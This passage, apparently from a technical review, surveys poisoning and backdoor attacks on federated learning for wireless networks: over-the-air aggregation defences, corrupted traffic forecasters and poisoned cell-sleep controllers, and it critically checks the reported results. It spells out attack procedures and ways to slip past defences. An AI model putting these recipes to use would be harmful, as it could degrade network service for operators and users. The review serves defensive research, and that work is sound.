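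These calculations assume that each device transmits only in its own group's slot. A malicious device that transmitted in every slot could contaminate every group, and the server could not identify the device from the sums. If the energy limit applied to the whole round, the device would have to split its energy between the slots, but with a strong channel it might still have enough to contaminate them all.

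### Putting the suspects in one group

Random grouping scatters the attackers across groups, but the server would lose fewer honest updates if the attackers were all in one group. *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedSAC, a scheme that tries to group them this way. It applies the zero-trust principle of continual checking to decide on reputations, groups and weights together.

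In each round, the server does the following.

1. It updates every device's reputation from past rounds. A device gains reputation when the server accepts its group's sum and loses some when the server rejects it.
2. It treats the M devices with the lowest reputations as malicious, where M is the number of attackers it expects, and gives them a weight of zero.
3. It chooses weights for the other devices. Higher weights go to those that should improve the model most, after allowing for noise. A fairness condition keeps any device from contributing too little over the long run.
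4. It ranks all the devices by channel gain divided by weight and cuts the ranking into equal groups. Dividing by a weight of zero gives infinity, so the suspects all end up at the same end of the ranking.
5. Each group transmits over the air in its own slot.
6. The server compares the direction of each group's sum with an update from its own clean data, as in FLTrust. It rejects sums that point too far away and adds up the rest.

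Ranking by channel also reduces noise, because the weakest device in a group limits how strongly the others can transmit. Suppose four devices with equal weights have channel gains of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. The noise power in a pair's sum is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its weaker gain. Pairing 0.2 with 0.3 and 0.9 with 1.0 gives 25 + 1.2 = 26.2. Pairing each weak device with a strong one gives 25 + 11.1 = 36.1, so the ranked pairs have about 27% less noise power.

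A device's reputation is the sum, over past rounds, of

weight × contribution × (1 if accepted, −α if rejected)

The penalty α must be large enough that attackers lose reputation on average. If p is the probability that the server rejects a group containing an attacker, α must be greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 0.25 when p = 80%. But α must not be so large that honest devices also lose reputation through occasional mistaken rejections. For the first ten rounds of the simulation, the server collected reputations but did not yet use them to form groups.

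Yao and colleagues simulated 40 devices between 150 and 500 metres from the server, six of them malicious. Each device had images from only one of ten classes, an extreme case of non-IID data. The simulation limited transmit power to one milliwatt. The table compares FedSAC with a scheme that checked groups in the same way but formed them at random.

| Images | Attack | Gain in accuracy | Fewer rounds to match random grouping |
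|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Reversed updates | 4.5% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Reversed updates | 6.2% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 7.1% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Swapped labels | 5.9% | 54% |

On the digits, FedSAC came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers or noise, but the gap was wider on CIFAR-10. FedSAC's advantage over random grouping was larger at low transmit power, because the ranked groups were less affected by noise.

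Another test kept the total airtime fixed, so using more groups meant running fewer rounds. Random grouping did best with five groups, and FedSAC did best with two. FedSAC can work with two groups because it has clean data for judging their sums, whereas taking the median of one good sum and one bad one would not show which was bad.

With two groups, the server still discards many honest updates. If it identifies all six attackers and puts them in one group of 20, it also rejects the updates from the 14 honest devices in that group. Which honest devices it puts there depends on their channels and weights. When Yao and colleagues kept all the weights equal and ranked devices only by channel, accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely improved and sometimes fell. Honest devices whose channels resembled an attacker's were repeatedly put in the attacker's group, and the model learned too little from their data.

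FedSAC needs more information than random grouping does. The server must have clean data and a good estimate of the number of attackers. Each device must also report the length of its gradient, which determines how much the device seems to contribute, and a malicious device could lie about this length. Choosing the weights also takes a lot of computation. The work in each step grows with the 3.5th power of the number of devices, so doubling the number of devices multiplies the work by about 11.

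### Receiving a histogram instead of a sum

Slots can also correspond to values rather than to groups of devices. *Robust Over-the-Air Computation with Type-Based Multiple Access* (Martinez-Gost, Pérez-Neira and Lagunas, 2025) divides the range of a parameter into L levels and gives each level its own frequency or time slot. Each device transmits in the slot for its value. The signal strength in each slot shows how many devices sent that level, so the server receives a histogram.

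The server can read the median directly from a histogram or remove outliers before it calculates the average. Martinez-Gost and colleagues remove outliers. They first discard extreme values. If a level has a much higher count than both of its neighbours, which may mean that several attackers have chosen it, they replace its count with the average of the neighbouring counts.

With 50 devices, three of them malicious, a model trained with plain over-the-air aggregation recognised only 10% of handwritten digits, the same as guessing. With the histogram method, accuracy was close to what it was without an attack. In a separate test with 10,000 devices and 256 levels, the error in the average barely rose as the number of attackers increased. Results were similar at 5 and 30 decibels, because noise has little effect when so many signals are added together.

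The method uses L slots for every parameter instead of one. With 256 levels, it uses less bandwidth than separate analogue transmissions only when more than 256 devices take part. Fewer levels would require fewer slots but would round the updates more coarsely.

The tests also make the attackers easier to catch. The attackers all choose the same level, which produces a spike that would not appear if they spread out over several neighbouring levels. They also transmit no more strongly than honest devices, although Martinez-Gost and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could. An attacker whose signal arrived five times as strong would look like five devices. In the example with five honest values and one of −50, it would count as much as all the honest devices together, and the median would no longer be reliable.

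### Separate uploads for suspicious devices

*Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Trust-Then-Inspect. Trusted devices transmit together over the air, while suspicious ones upload separately so that the server can examine their updates.

Each device first reports a few statistics about its update. For images, these are the update's direction relative to the global model, its relative size, and how much of it is concentrated in the largest 1% of its values. The server combines these statistics into a trust score and ranks the devices. The top half transmit over the air, the next 30% upload separately, and the server excludes the bottom 20%.

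The server then compares each separate update with the trusted sum, one layer of the neural network at a time. A backdoor may be hard to see in the update as a whole but stand out in the last few layers. The server uses a suspicious device's update only if the device passes in at least 60% of the layers. The server also counts how often it has accepted each device, and after an initial period it drops those with unusually low counts.

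With 20 devices, this takes seven blocks: one for the ten trusted devices and six for the suspicious ones. Random grouping would need 13 groups to guarantee that most groups contain no attacker when there are six attackers, as in the simulations.

Ma, Lee and colleagues used non-IID data and tested attacks whose false updates stay close to honest ones in size or direction. Without a defence, two of these attacks succeeded on 82% to 100% of inputs containing the trigger, depending on the data and the network, while the model's normal accuracy changed little. The Trust-Then-Inspect defence made the backdoors much less successful and kept accuracy competitive. Ranking devices by a single statistic worked less well, because an attacker could design its update to look normal on that statistic.

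Because the proportions are fixed, the server excludes four of the 20 devices in every round, even when nobody is attacking. The proportions can also be too lenient. If an attacker reaches the top half, its update goes into the sum that the server uses as its standard for judging the suspicious devices.

The scheme also assumes that an attacker may fully control a device's data and training but cannot misreport the statistics of the update it sends. Enforcing this would require something like attestation for the software that calculates the statistics and for its link to the transmitter. Otherwise, a compromised device could report perfect scores, join the trusted half, and send a different update, which the server would never see separately from the others.

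## What does poisoning do to forecasts of network traffic?

An operator has to commit capacity before demand arrives, so it needs a forecast of how much data each cell will carry in the next interval. The forecast helps it decide how many resource blocks to reserve for a network slice, which cells can sleep, and when to shift users from a full cell to its neighbours. An error in the forecast can affect all these decisions.

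Researchers have poisoned such forecasting models in experiments on real traffic records, and report errors hundreds or even millions of times the normal size. Some of these results are hard to reconcile with how the aggregation rules work. Neither of the two main studies uses its forecasts to assign network capacity.

### How base stations train a forecaster together

Each base station records its own traffic, one figure per time interval, and turns the record into training examples. The input is the last few figures together with those for the same time on earlier days, and the right answer is the figure that came next:

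forecast = f(recent traffic, traffic at the same time on earlier days; w)

The station adjusts the model's parameters, w, to reduce the squared difference between forecast and actual traffic, and uploads the result as its update. All the stations use the global model built from these updates, so a few malicious stations can spoil the forecasts for every cell.

The studies report two measures of error. The mean absolute error is the average difference between the forecast and the actual traffic, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low. The mean squared error averages the squares of those differences, so large errors count for more. If one forecast is off by 1 and another by 3, the mean absolute error is 2 and the mean squared error is 5.

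Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, Telecom Italia's records of text messages, calls and internet use in Milan. The dataset divides the city into 10,000 squares, each about 235 metres across, and researchers treat each square as if it were the area served by one base station.

### One bad round can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zheng and Li, 2022) assumes that the attacker controls real stations, which do not communicate with one another. Each malicious station has access only to its own traffic and the global models it has received. In every round it joins, it does the following.

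1. It starts from the previous global model instead of the current one, which undoes the latest progress.
2. It trains on its own traffic to make the forecasts worse, in steps a tenth the size of an honest station's.
3. It subtracts the current global model from the result, multiplies the difference by about 1,000 and sends that as its update.

The stations all start from the same old model, so they push in similar directions without having to agree on one.

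The simulation used 100 squares, 20 of them malicious. The server picked ten squares at random in each of 100 rounds. The table shows the mean absolute error for internet traffic in Milan.

| Aggregation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 0.23 |
| Plain averaging | 5,941 |
| Multi-Krum | 8,509 |
| Trimmed mean | 28,328 |
| Median | 152 |
| Size limit, then plain averaging | 0.28 |
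| Size limit, then Multi-Krum | 0.24 |
| Size limit, then trimmed mean | 0.25 |
| Size limit, then median | 0.25 |

The robust rules failed because the server received updates from only ten stations per round. On average two of the ten were malicious, but there was about a 92% chance that at least five were malicious in at least one of the 100 rounds. Five are enough to corrupt the median, and with malicious updates magnified a thousandfold, one such round can ruin the model.

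The size limit protected the forecast. In each round, the server finds the median length of the updates and treats any update more than 40 times the median as suspect. A second test is based on how much the lengths vary. The limit is loose so that honest training would always pass. The malicious stations shrink their updates until they pass too, which removes most of the harm.

Zheng and Li report remaining damage of about 20% of the mean squared error, but their detailed results vary. With the size limit and Multi-Krum together, the error rose by 5% to 16% for the three kinds of traffic in Milan, but by 91% for text messages in Trentino, a second area they tested.

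They also tested a forecaster trained centrally on raw records that the stations upload. Malicious stations could alter each of their figures by at most 20% of the range of their own traffic. These alterations roughly doubled the mean absolute error for Milan's internet traffic, from 0.23 to 0.46. That error is far smaller than 5,941, but an operator might take much longer to notice it.

The best defence against these false records was to discard the examples in which traffic jumped most from one interval to the next, which brought the error back down to 0.28. This defence relies on traffic normally changing gradually. At the stadium, a jump might be the start of a match, so the filter could remove the examples that the model needs to forecast traffic at the next match.

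### Fake traffic injection

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, thought it unrealistic that an attacker could easily take over real base stations. Their attacker adds fake ones instead, which assumes that the operator's system would admit them. As in MPAF, the earlier attack with fake devices, the fake stations receive only the global model w, and the attacker uses them to pull the model towards a chosen base model w′.

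In each round, every fake station sends the model

η × w′ + (1 − η) × w

where η is a number greater than 1. Despite the name "fake traffic injection", the attack involves no false traffic figures, only false parameters.

The formula can also be written as w + η × (w′ − w). This matches MPAF's formula, except that η is much smaller than the factor of a million typical of MPAF. Zhang and colleagues argue that a server would easily spot updates as large as MPAF's, but that their own are hard to tell from honest ones.

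The procedure for choosing η does not support this. It starts at 10 and tries adding 5, then 2.5, and so on, keeping each increase if it moves the false model further from the global one. But the distance between the two models is η times the distance from w to w′, so every increase is kept and η climbs towards 20. The attacker never compares the false model with an honest one.

Under plain averaging, it is easy to see why this wrecks the forecast. If fakes make up 20% of the stations and honest training changes little, each round multiplies the gap between the global model and the base model by

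1 − 0.2 × η

With η = 20, this is −3, so in each round the global model overshoots the base model and ends up three times as far away on the other side. After ten rounds the gap is about 59,000 times its original size.

### The results for nine aggregation rules

Zhang and colleagues picked 100 base stations at random from the Milan internet data and set the share of malicious stations at 20%. They compared their attack with five others under eight existing aggregation rules, including plain averaging, and under their own rule, GLID (global-local inconsistency detection). The existing rules included FABA, which discards the models furthest from the average, and FLAIR, which gives less weight to stations whose updates often reverse direction.

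The table shows the mean absolute error for four of the attacks. The researchers recorded any error above 100 as 100.

| Rule | No attack | Random values | MPAF | Zheng and Li | Fake traffic injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.211 | 100 | 100 | 0.698 | 100 |
| Median | 0.211 | 0.212 | 0.211 | 0.217 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.212 | 0.239 | 100 |
| Krum | 0.221 | 0.225 | 100 | 0.225 | 100 |
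| FoolsGold | 0.213 | 100 | 100 | 0.934 | 100 |
| FABA | 0.219 | 100 | 100 | 0.623 | 100 |
| FLTrust | 0.242 | 0.240 | 100 | 3.182 | 100 |
| FLAIR | 0.216 | 100 | 100 | 0.250 | 100 |
| GLID | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.212 | 72.4 |

Fake traffic injection defeated all eight existing rules. GLID's error of 72.4 is about 340 times the normal error, though Zhang and colleagues present it as a success because it is below 100. If they scaled the traffic figures to have a standard deviation of 1, as is common before training a neural network, then always predicting the average would give an error of 1 or less, and an operator would get better forecasts that way than from the model.

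The attack was much weaker with fewer fakes. Under the median, 5% fakes raised the error to 0.229 and 10% raised it to 0.258, about 22% above normal. At 20%, the error reached the cap. The attack was also weaker when η started at 1 instead of 10, raising the error under the median only to 0.501.

### Can the median really fail this badly?

The jump from 0.258 to more than 100 is surprising. If 80 honest stations and 20 fakes each send a value for one parameter, and the fakes all send a very high one, the server sorts the 100 values and averages the 50th and 51st, which are both honest. In any one round, the fakes can therefore raise the median, but not beyond the range of honest values.

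The fakes could do more harm by pushing a parameter in the same direction every round. But if they push it upwards, more and more honest stations should send values that bring it back down as it rises. Once 51 of the 80 honest stations do so, the median falls whatever the fakes send. This suggests that the error should level off long before it reaches several hundred times normal. It does not prove that the error must stay small, because the argument covers one parameter at a time and the parameters of a neural network affect one another.

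Krum's result is even harder to explain. When the false models are far from the honest ones, each false model has only 19 close neighbours, while an honest station's model has up to 79. Krum should therefore pick an honest model and be unaffected by the false ones.

This might be because the server used only some of the stations in each round, as in the simulation by Zheng and Li. With ten stations per round and 100 rounds, the chance that at least half the stations are malicious in at least one round is about 6.5% when 10% of all stations are malicious, 92% when 20% are, and almost 100% when 30% are. This matches part of the pattern, since the median held up at 10% and broke down at 30% under every attack that Zhang and colleagues tried.

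But they do not mention any such sampling, and it would not explain why MPAF left the median's error at 0.211 with 20% fakes. MPAF uses the same formula as the other attack, with a larger factor. The median ignores how far an extreme value is from the rest, so both attacks should affect it in much the same way if they use similar base models. In a round with a malicious majority, MPAF could have done at least as much damage. The published description does not explain the difference, so the figure of 100 for the median is weak evidence that the median would fail in practice with 20% fakes.

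### Why GLID should miss the fakes

For each parameter, the GLID server calculates the mean and standard deviation of the received values, discards those more than three standard deviations from the mean, and takes a weighted average of the rest. A value's weight is the standard deviation divided by the value's distance from the mean, so values near the mean count for more.

A large group of false values defeats the first step by inflating the standard deviation. Suppose 80 honest stations send 0 and 20 fakes send 1,000. The mean is 200 and the standard deviation is 400, so the fakes are only two standard deviations from the mean, and GLID keeps all of them. Sending a million instead would make no difference. If a share p of the values are identical outliers and the honest values are close together, the outliers are at most

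√((1 − p)/p)

standard deviations from the mean. This is 2 when p is 20% and exactly 3 when p is 10%, so a three-deviation rule can catch such outliers only if they make up less than a tenth of the values.

GLID cannot discard all 20 false values for a parameter, even if the fakes send different ones. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a ninth of any set of numbers can be three or more standard deviations from the mean. With 100 stations, GLID can therefore discard at most 11 values, which leaves at least nine of the false ones.

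The weights reduce the error caused by the false values, but not enough. In the example, each honest value gets a weight of 2 and each false one gets 0.5, so the weighted average is about 59, compared with 200 for the plain average and 0 for the honest stations alone. If each false value were a million, the weighted average would be about 59,000.

Yet GLID's error in the table stays at 0.211 or 0.212 against attacks that, according to Zhang and colleagues, multiplied false updates by 1,000. The three-deviation rule cannot easily produce such low errors when 20% of stations are malicious. The scores may have come from discarding a fixed percentage of values at each end, which works much like the trimmed mean, with the adaptive rule contributing little. In a separate test under fake traffic injection, Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest 30% and the highest 30% of values and got an error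 of 72.382, almost identical to the 72.383 they report for GLID with its standard settings.

In the test of fixed cuts, removing the lowest 20% and the highest 10% kept the error at 0.218 against the random attack, but removing the lowest 10% and the highest 20% let it reach 100. The two cuts should have performed about equally well, because random values should be about as likely to be too high as too low.

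The two measures of error are also inconsistent. A set of forecasts with a mean absolute error of 72.4 must have a mean squared error of at least 72.4², or about 5,240, but the paper gives 27.5. The same problem occurs with FLTrust under the attack by Zheng and Li, where the mean absolute error is 3.182 and the mean squared error is 1.208. The two measures may be on different scales, but either way the exact sizes of the larger errors are unreliable.

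### Follow-up studies

*Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, applies the attack and GLID to digital twins, virtual copies of network equipment that an operator uses to predict how the real equipment will behave. It reaches the same conclusions as the original paper but is not a second confirmation of them. In its first set of results, almost every mean absolute error below the cap is exactly 0.070 higher than in the original paper. For example, the error without an attack is 0.281 instead of 0.211, and GLID's error under fake traffic injection is 72.453 instead of 72.383. New training runs would be very unlikely to change so many results by the same amount.

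In *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning*, Ma, Yang and Jiao (2025) also warn that existing federated learning protocols are vulnerable to Byzantine attacks, in which malicious participants may send anything. They propose a robust, asynchronous method for traffic forecasting, in which the server updates the model without waiting for every station.

No other team appears to have repeated the fake traffic injection experiments. An independent run with published code, in which every station took part in every round, would show whether the median really fails.

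Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil (2026) come closer to the decision about capacity, but they attack a forecaster already in use, not its training. The attacker cannot change past traffic figures and does not know future ones. It estimates the coming load, queries the model, and then alters the input to do the most harm by a chosen measure. A forecaster trained entirely by honest stations could still be vulnerable to this.

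### From a wrong forecast to misallocated capacity

Zhang and colleagues write that wrong forecasts can cause congestion, poor service and wasted resources. This is a reasonable inference, but their experiments measure only the forecast error. The harm depends on the direction of the error, when and where it occurs, and how the operator uses the forecast to allocate capacity.

Suppose demand in a cell will be 60 megabits per second in the next hour. Each resource block carries 0.72 megabits per second, as in the earlier example of a device with a good signal. The operator reserves 20% more than the forecast as a safety margin.

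| Forecast (Mbit/s) | Capacity reserved (Mbit/s) | Resource blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72 | 100 | All demand served, 12 Mbit/s spare |
| 30 | 36 | 50 | 24 Mbit/s of demand not served |
| 90 | 108 | 150 | All demand served, 48 Mbit/s spare |

The second and third forecasts have the same absolute error, 30 megabits per second. But the low forecast leaves 40% of the demand unserved, while the high one reserves 50 extra blocks that another slice might have needed. Neither the mean absolute error nor the mean squared error distinguishes between the two, so the published results cannot show whether a poisoned forecaster would cause congestion or waste.

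The safety margin covers small errors. A forecast of 50 would still reserve the 60 that the cell needs. If the average error in this cell were normally 5 megabits per second, the 22% increase caused by 10% fakes under the median would raise it to about 6. The error would still be within the margin in most hours, but it would exceed the margin in a few more hours than before.

An average can also hide where the errors are. If the mean absolute error across 100 cells rises by 1 megabit per second, every cell's forecast might be slightly worse, or the forecast for the stadium's cell might be off by an extra 100 megabits per second while the rest are unchanged. The margin would probably cover the first case but not the second.

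Very large errors may be less dangerous than they look, because they are easy to detect. An error 340 times the normal 5 megabits per second would be 1,700 megabits per second. If the cell has 200 resource blocks, it can carry at most 144 megabits per second at this signal quality, so a forecast of 1,700 could not be right. The operator could use a simple check to reject it and substitute last week's traffic for the same hour. Without such a check, the operator might reserve every block or, if the forecast were negative, none.

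An attacker who wanted to cause congestion would therefore do better to make the forecast plausible but too low, and only at busy times. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zheng and Li tested this. Both tried to raise the error across all traffic, which is easier to measure but also easier for an operator to notice.

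## What happens to throughput and energy use when a poisoned model runs the network?

An operator can check a traffic forecast before acting on it, but when a reinforcement learning model controls the network, its output is an action, such as putting a cell to sleep. Researchers can then measure the harm from poisoning in lost throughput (the data the network delivers per second) and wasted energy, as well as model error.

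*Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed results, from a simulated network in which an attacker had compromised three of 20 small base stations. The most harmful attack tested cut throughput by 69.3% and energy efficiency by 79.5%. Experiments on other control functions also used simulations or stored signals, and nobody appears to have published a test on a live network.

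### How a base station learns when to sleep

The simulated network has one large base station, which always stays on, and 20 small ones. A small station can be active, asleep or in deep sleep. Sleep uses 50% as much energy as active mode and deep sleep uses 15%, but a station takes longer to wake from deep sleep. While a small station sleeps, the large one has to serve its users.

Each small station trains its own neural network by reinforcement learning. The state it observes at every time step consists of whether the station is asleep, its current throughput, and the recent traffic on both the small station and the large one. The action is to select one of the three modes, and the reward is

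reward = 0.25 × throughput − packet loss − 0.05 × power

so one extra unit of throughput is worth as much as saving five units of power.

The neural network estimates a value for each action, which is the total reward the station can expect if it takes that action now. A reward one step later counts for 80% as much. The station usually takes the action with the highest value. Training then moves the estimate for that action towards

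target = reward + 0.8 × highest value in the next state

If the reward is 2 and the best action in the next state has a value of 7.5, the target is 8.

The large station acts as the server, averaging the 20 models with equal weights and sending back the result. Each model has only about 3,300 parameters, so an upload would take about 0.15 seconds over one resource block with a good signal. The small stations each serve 3 to 11 users and have different amounts of traffic, so their data are non-IID.

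### Three ways to poison the sleep controller

In the simplest attack, the malicious stations pick high-reward records from their own experience, about 5% of all their records, and change the rewards from positive to negative. They then train as usual, and the resulting model learns to avoid some of the best decisions.

The second attack generates false parameters and needs no training data. The attacker takes part normally at first and saves each global model it receives. It then trains a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network imitates the parameters and another tries to distinguish the imitations from real parameters. Once the imitations are good enough, the attacker feeds the generator a different kind of random noise, so its output still resembles real parameters but no longer contains what the stations have learned.

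The attacker generates only the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into values for the three actions, and copies the other layers from the latest global model. The last layer has 99 parameters, about 3% of the total. As described, the attack leaves an obvious clue, because the other 97% exactly match the model the server has just sent out, and honest training would change many of them. The attacker could hide this by adding a little noise to the copied parameters.

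The third attack reverses the training but keeps the false model close to the global one. An honest station minimises the squared difference between the target and its estimate. A malicious one instead minimises

(target + estimate)² + ω × ‖w − w_global‖²

The first term is smallest when the estimate is the negative of the target. If the correct values for active, sleep and deep sleep in a busy hour are 8, 3 and 1, their negatives are −8, −3 and −1, so deep sleep looks like the best choice. The second term, weighted by ω, penalises distance from the global model.

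The table shows the losses with three malicious stations and plain averaging. Energy efficiency is throughput divided by power, so the two measured changes also imply a change in power if both refer to the same traffic load.

| Attack | Throughput | Energy efficiency | Implied power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped rewards | −10.2% | −3.9% | −7% |
| Generated parameters | −36.5% | −28.7% | −11% |
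| Reversed training | −69.3% | −79.5% | +50% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives losses of 34% and 77% for the two stronger attacks but does not specify the metric.

The implied rise in power under reversed training suggests that the small stations are awake when traffic is light and asleep when it is heavy. The large station cannot make up for this. If it has 100 resource blocks that each carry 0.72 megabits per second, it can deliver 72 megabits per second. At the highest load in the simulation, total demand on the 20 small stations is up to 360 megabits per second, so if they were all asleep then, four-fifths of that demand would go unserved.

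An attacker who controls the sleep software on three stations could also switch them off. If all the small stations carried equal traffic, this would cut their total throughput by at most 15%. Flipping rewards reduces it by 10.2%, so it may do no more harm than switching the stations off, although it would be harder to trace. The two stronger attacks clearly spread to honest stations.

The loss under reversed training is surprisingly large. Suppose 17 honest stations value three actions at 8, 3 and 1, while three malicious ones value them at −8, −3 and −1. The averages are 5.6, 2.1 and 0.7, so the first action, staying active, still looks best. This example averages the networks' outputs, but federated learning averages their parameters, which can have a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues do not explain, however, how 15% of the stations overturn the decisions of the rest.

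The simulated network also has no safeguard outside the model. An operator could, for example, add a fixed rule that wakes small stations whenever the large one is nearly full. This would limit the loss of throughput, but not the energy wasted by stations that stay awake unnecessarily.

### How much the defences recovered

Zhang and colleagues compared a version of Krum with two defences of their own. The first is a two-step filter that uses an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct data.

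1. The server calculates how far each station's model has moved from the last global model. It selects a few stations whose distances are closest to everyone else's and treats them as reliable.
2. It trains the autoencoder on the reliable models and uses it to reconstruct all 20. A model unlike the reliable ones should be harder to reconstruct, so the server excludes every model with an above-average error.

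At least one model will have an above-average error unless all the errors are equal, so the filter excludes honest stations even when nobody is attacking. If the errors of 20 honest stations were spread evenly, the filter would exclude ten of them.

The second defence uses knowledge distillation, in which one model is trained to match another's outputs instead of copying its parameters. Each station keeps a local model, which controls when the station sleeps, and a separate copy of the global model. The station runs both models on its own data and measures how much their outputs differ.

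- If the difference is below a threshold, the local model learns from the copy as well as from the station's own data.
- If the difference is above the threshold, the local model learns only from the station's own data. The copy is trained to imitate the local model, which removes some of the poison.

The station then uploads the copy, and the server averages the copies as before. The defence doesn't change the size of the uploads, so it needs no extra bandwidth, but each station has to run and train two models.

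The table shows throughput and energy efficiency, in that order, as percentages of their levels without an attack.

| Attack | No defence | Krum | Autoencoder filter | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped rewards | 89.8 and 96.1 | At least 95 for both | Almost 100 for both | At least 95 for both |
| Generated parameters | 63.5 and 71.3 | Little better than no defence | About 82 and 78 | 95.3 and 95.7 |
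| Reversed training | 30.7 and 20.5 | Up to 74.6 and 72.3 | Up to 81.2 and 82.3 | Almost 100, and at least 94.2 |

The defence tests with flipped rewards used five malicious stations instead of three, so the defences recovered more than the first row shows. For generated parameters, the autoencoder figures are correct only if the reported gains of 29.9% and 9.4% are relative to the network under attack.

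Krum did badly against generated parameters, but this is weak evidence against Krum itself because the version in this study differs from the original. The original compares the updates themselves. As printed, Zhang and colleagues' formula compares only how far each model has moved from the global model, so two models that have moved equally far in opposite directions count as identical. It also compares each model with all the others, whereas the original compares it with only the closest ones.

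The autoencoder filter has the same weakness in its first step, because it picks the reliable stations by distance alone. But it can identify which stations to investigate, which distillation cannot do. An operator might want to use both, with distillation protecting the network while engineers look for the compromised stations.

In another test, the attackers began reversing their training at about episode 50 (an episode is one simulated day), and the stations began defending with distillation at about episode 125. Energy efficiency and throughput fell after the attack began and recovered after the defence began. So the defence can help a network that is already running on a poisoned model, at least in simulation.

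### What the distillation guarantee is worth

Zhang and colleagues also give a proof that distillation limits the harm from any poisoning attack. It converts the values of the three actions into probabilities that add up to 1, with higher values giving higher probabilities. If the local model's probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the copy's are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

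D = p₁ × ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ × ln(p₂/q₂) + p₃ × ln(p₃/q₃)

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose the local model gives the best action a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.3 and 0.1. To make the copy choose a different action, the attacker has to raise the second probability at least to the level of the first. The cheapest way is to make both 0.45 and leave the third at 0.1. The divergence is then

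0.6 × ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.173 − 0.122 = 0.051

If the threshold allows an average divergence of 0.01 and every situation is like this one, the attacker can change the action in at most 0.01/0.051, or about 20%, of situations. A lower threshold gives more protection, but the stations learn less from one another. The paper does not give the threshold used in the simulation, so the bound cannot be calculated for the reported results.

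The printed formula uses the exponentials of the action values but omits dividing them by their sum, the step that turns them into probabilities. The probabilities in the example correspond to action values of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, whose exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1. For these values, the printed formula gives 0.51 instead of 0.051, which makes the bound 2% instead of 20%. Adding the same number to all three action values would change the bound again, even though the probabilities and the chosen action would stay the same.

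The proof also measures the divergence D in the wrong direction, from the local model to the copy, whereas the stations measure it from the copy to the local model. The two directions generally give different values. The mistake is harmless here because the smallest divergence that changes the action is never lower in the stations' direction. In the example, that minimum is 0.053, which lowers the bound to 19%.

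A more serious problem is that the formula divides the threshold by the average divergence needed to change an action, while an attacker can concentrate on situations that need less. Suppose half the situations are like the example, and in the other half the local model's probabilities are 0.46, 0.44 and 0.1. Changing the action in one of these near ties takes a divergence of only about 0.0002. The average for all situations is 0.026, so the formula gives a limit of 39%. But the attacker could change the action in every near tie using very little of the allowed divergence, and use the rest on the clearer cases, changing about 69% of actions in total. The 39% is therefore not a true upper limit, although the changes in near ties would do little damage because the two best actions are almost equally good.

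Finally, the proof assumes that each station's own data are always enough to teach its local model the best action. If they were, the station would not need federated learning. While the local model is still learning, an attacker could keep the copy just below the threshold and move the local model away from the best action over many rounds.

The simulation results are therefore better evidence for distillation than the proof is, but they do not include a comparison with stations that stop sharing models and train alone. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 95% recovery comes from distillation and how much from ignoring a poisoned global model.

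### One malicious station out of eight

An earlier simulation by much of the same team suggests that stations would perform worse if they trained alone. *Distributed Attacks over Federated Reinforcement Learning-enabled Cell Sleep Control* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) simulated eight small stations with ten users each. When none of the stations was malicious, training together produced much higher rewards than training alone.

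One malicious station with 5% false data, or 0.625% of the data in the whole network, did substantial harm. At an average load of 70 megabits per second per station, the highest tested, false rewards cut energy efficiency by 18%. It is unclear what behaviour these rewards encouraged. The paper's text describes them as rewarding stations for staying active, which would waste energy, but its formula adds to the reward for sleeping, which would leave users without capacity.

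A backdoor cut energy efficiency by 52% at the same load. Very high traffic triggers it, putting a station into deep sleep when its users need it most. The attacker can trigger it by bringing in a phone that uses an enormous amount of data. A busy evening might also trigger it without the attacker, which would do more harm but make the backdoor easier for the operator to notice.

Two free riders, which sent back the previous global model instead of training their own, did less harm to the network's performance than one station with false rewards.

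Refined-Krum, the defence in this study, scores the models by the same distances as the later version of Krum, then sorts the scores and looks for an unusually large gap. If seven stations' models score between 1.0 and 1.5 and the eighth scores 4.0, the server excludes the eighth and averages the rest. If there is no clear gap, the server uses only one model. The large station also takes over the sleep decisions of every excluded station, so the attacker no longer controls any part of the network. Refined-Krum restored almost all of the energy efficiency lost to false rewards, but less of what was lost to the backdoor.

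### Poisoned measurements of the radio channel

A base station needs a measure of each user's signal quality to allocate resource blocks well. In channel estimation, a receiver compares a known reference signal with the signal that arrived to determine how the radio path changed it. The network uses the result to decide how much data to put in each block.

A wrong SINR estimate can waste capacity without any visible fault. If the true SINR is 15, a block can carry 4 bits per second per hertz. If the estimate is only 3, the network sends 2 bits per second per hertz and needs twice as many blocks for the same data. If the estimate is too high, the network sends data too fast for the user's device to decode.

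In *Robust Federated Learning for Wireless Networks*, Fang, Han and Schotten (2024) simulated ten small base stations that train a channel estimation model on measurements from 1,000 users. They considered a base station takeover unlikely. Their attackers are malicious users, or someone who intercepts the measurements on their way to the station, so the stations train correctly, but on false data.

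The attackers can send old measurements, repeat a single measurement, or reverse each value around the average. Old measurements did little harm because they resembled the current ones. Reversed measurements did much more harm because they cancel out what the model learns from genuine data.

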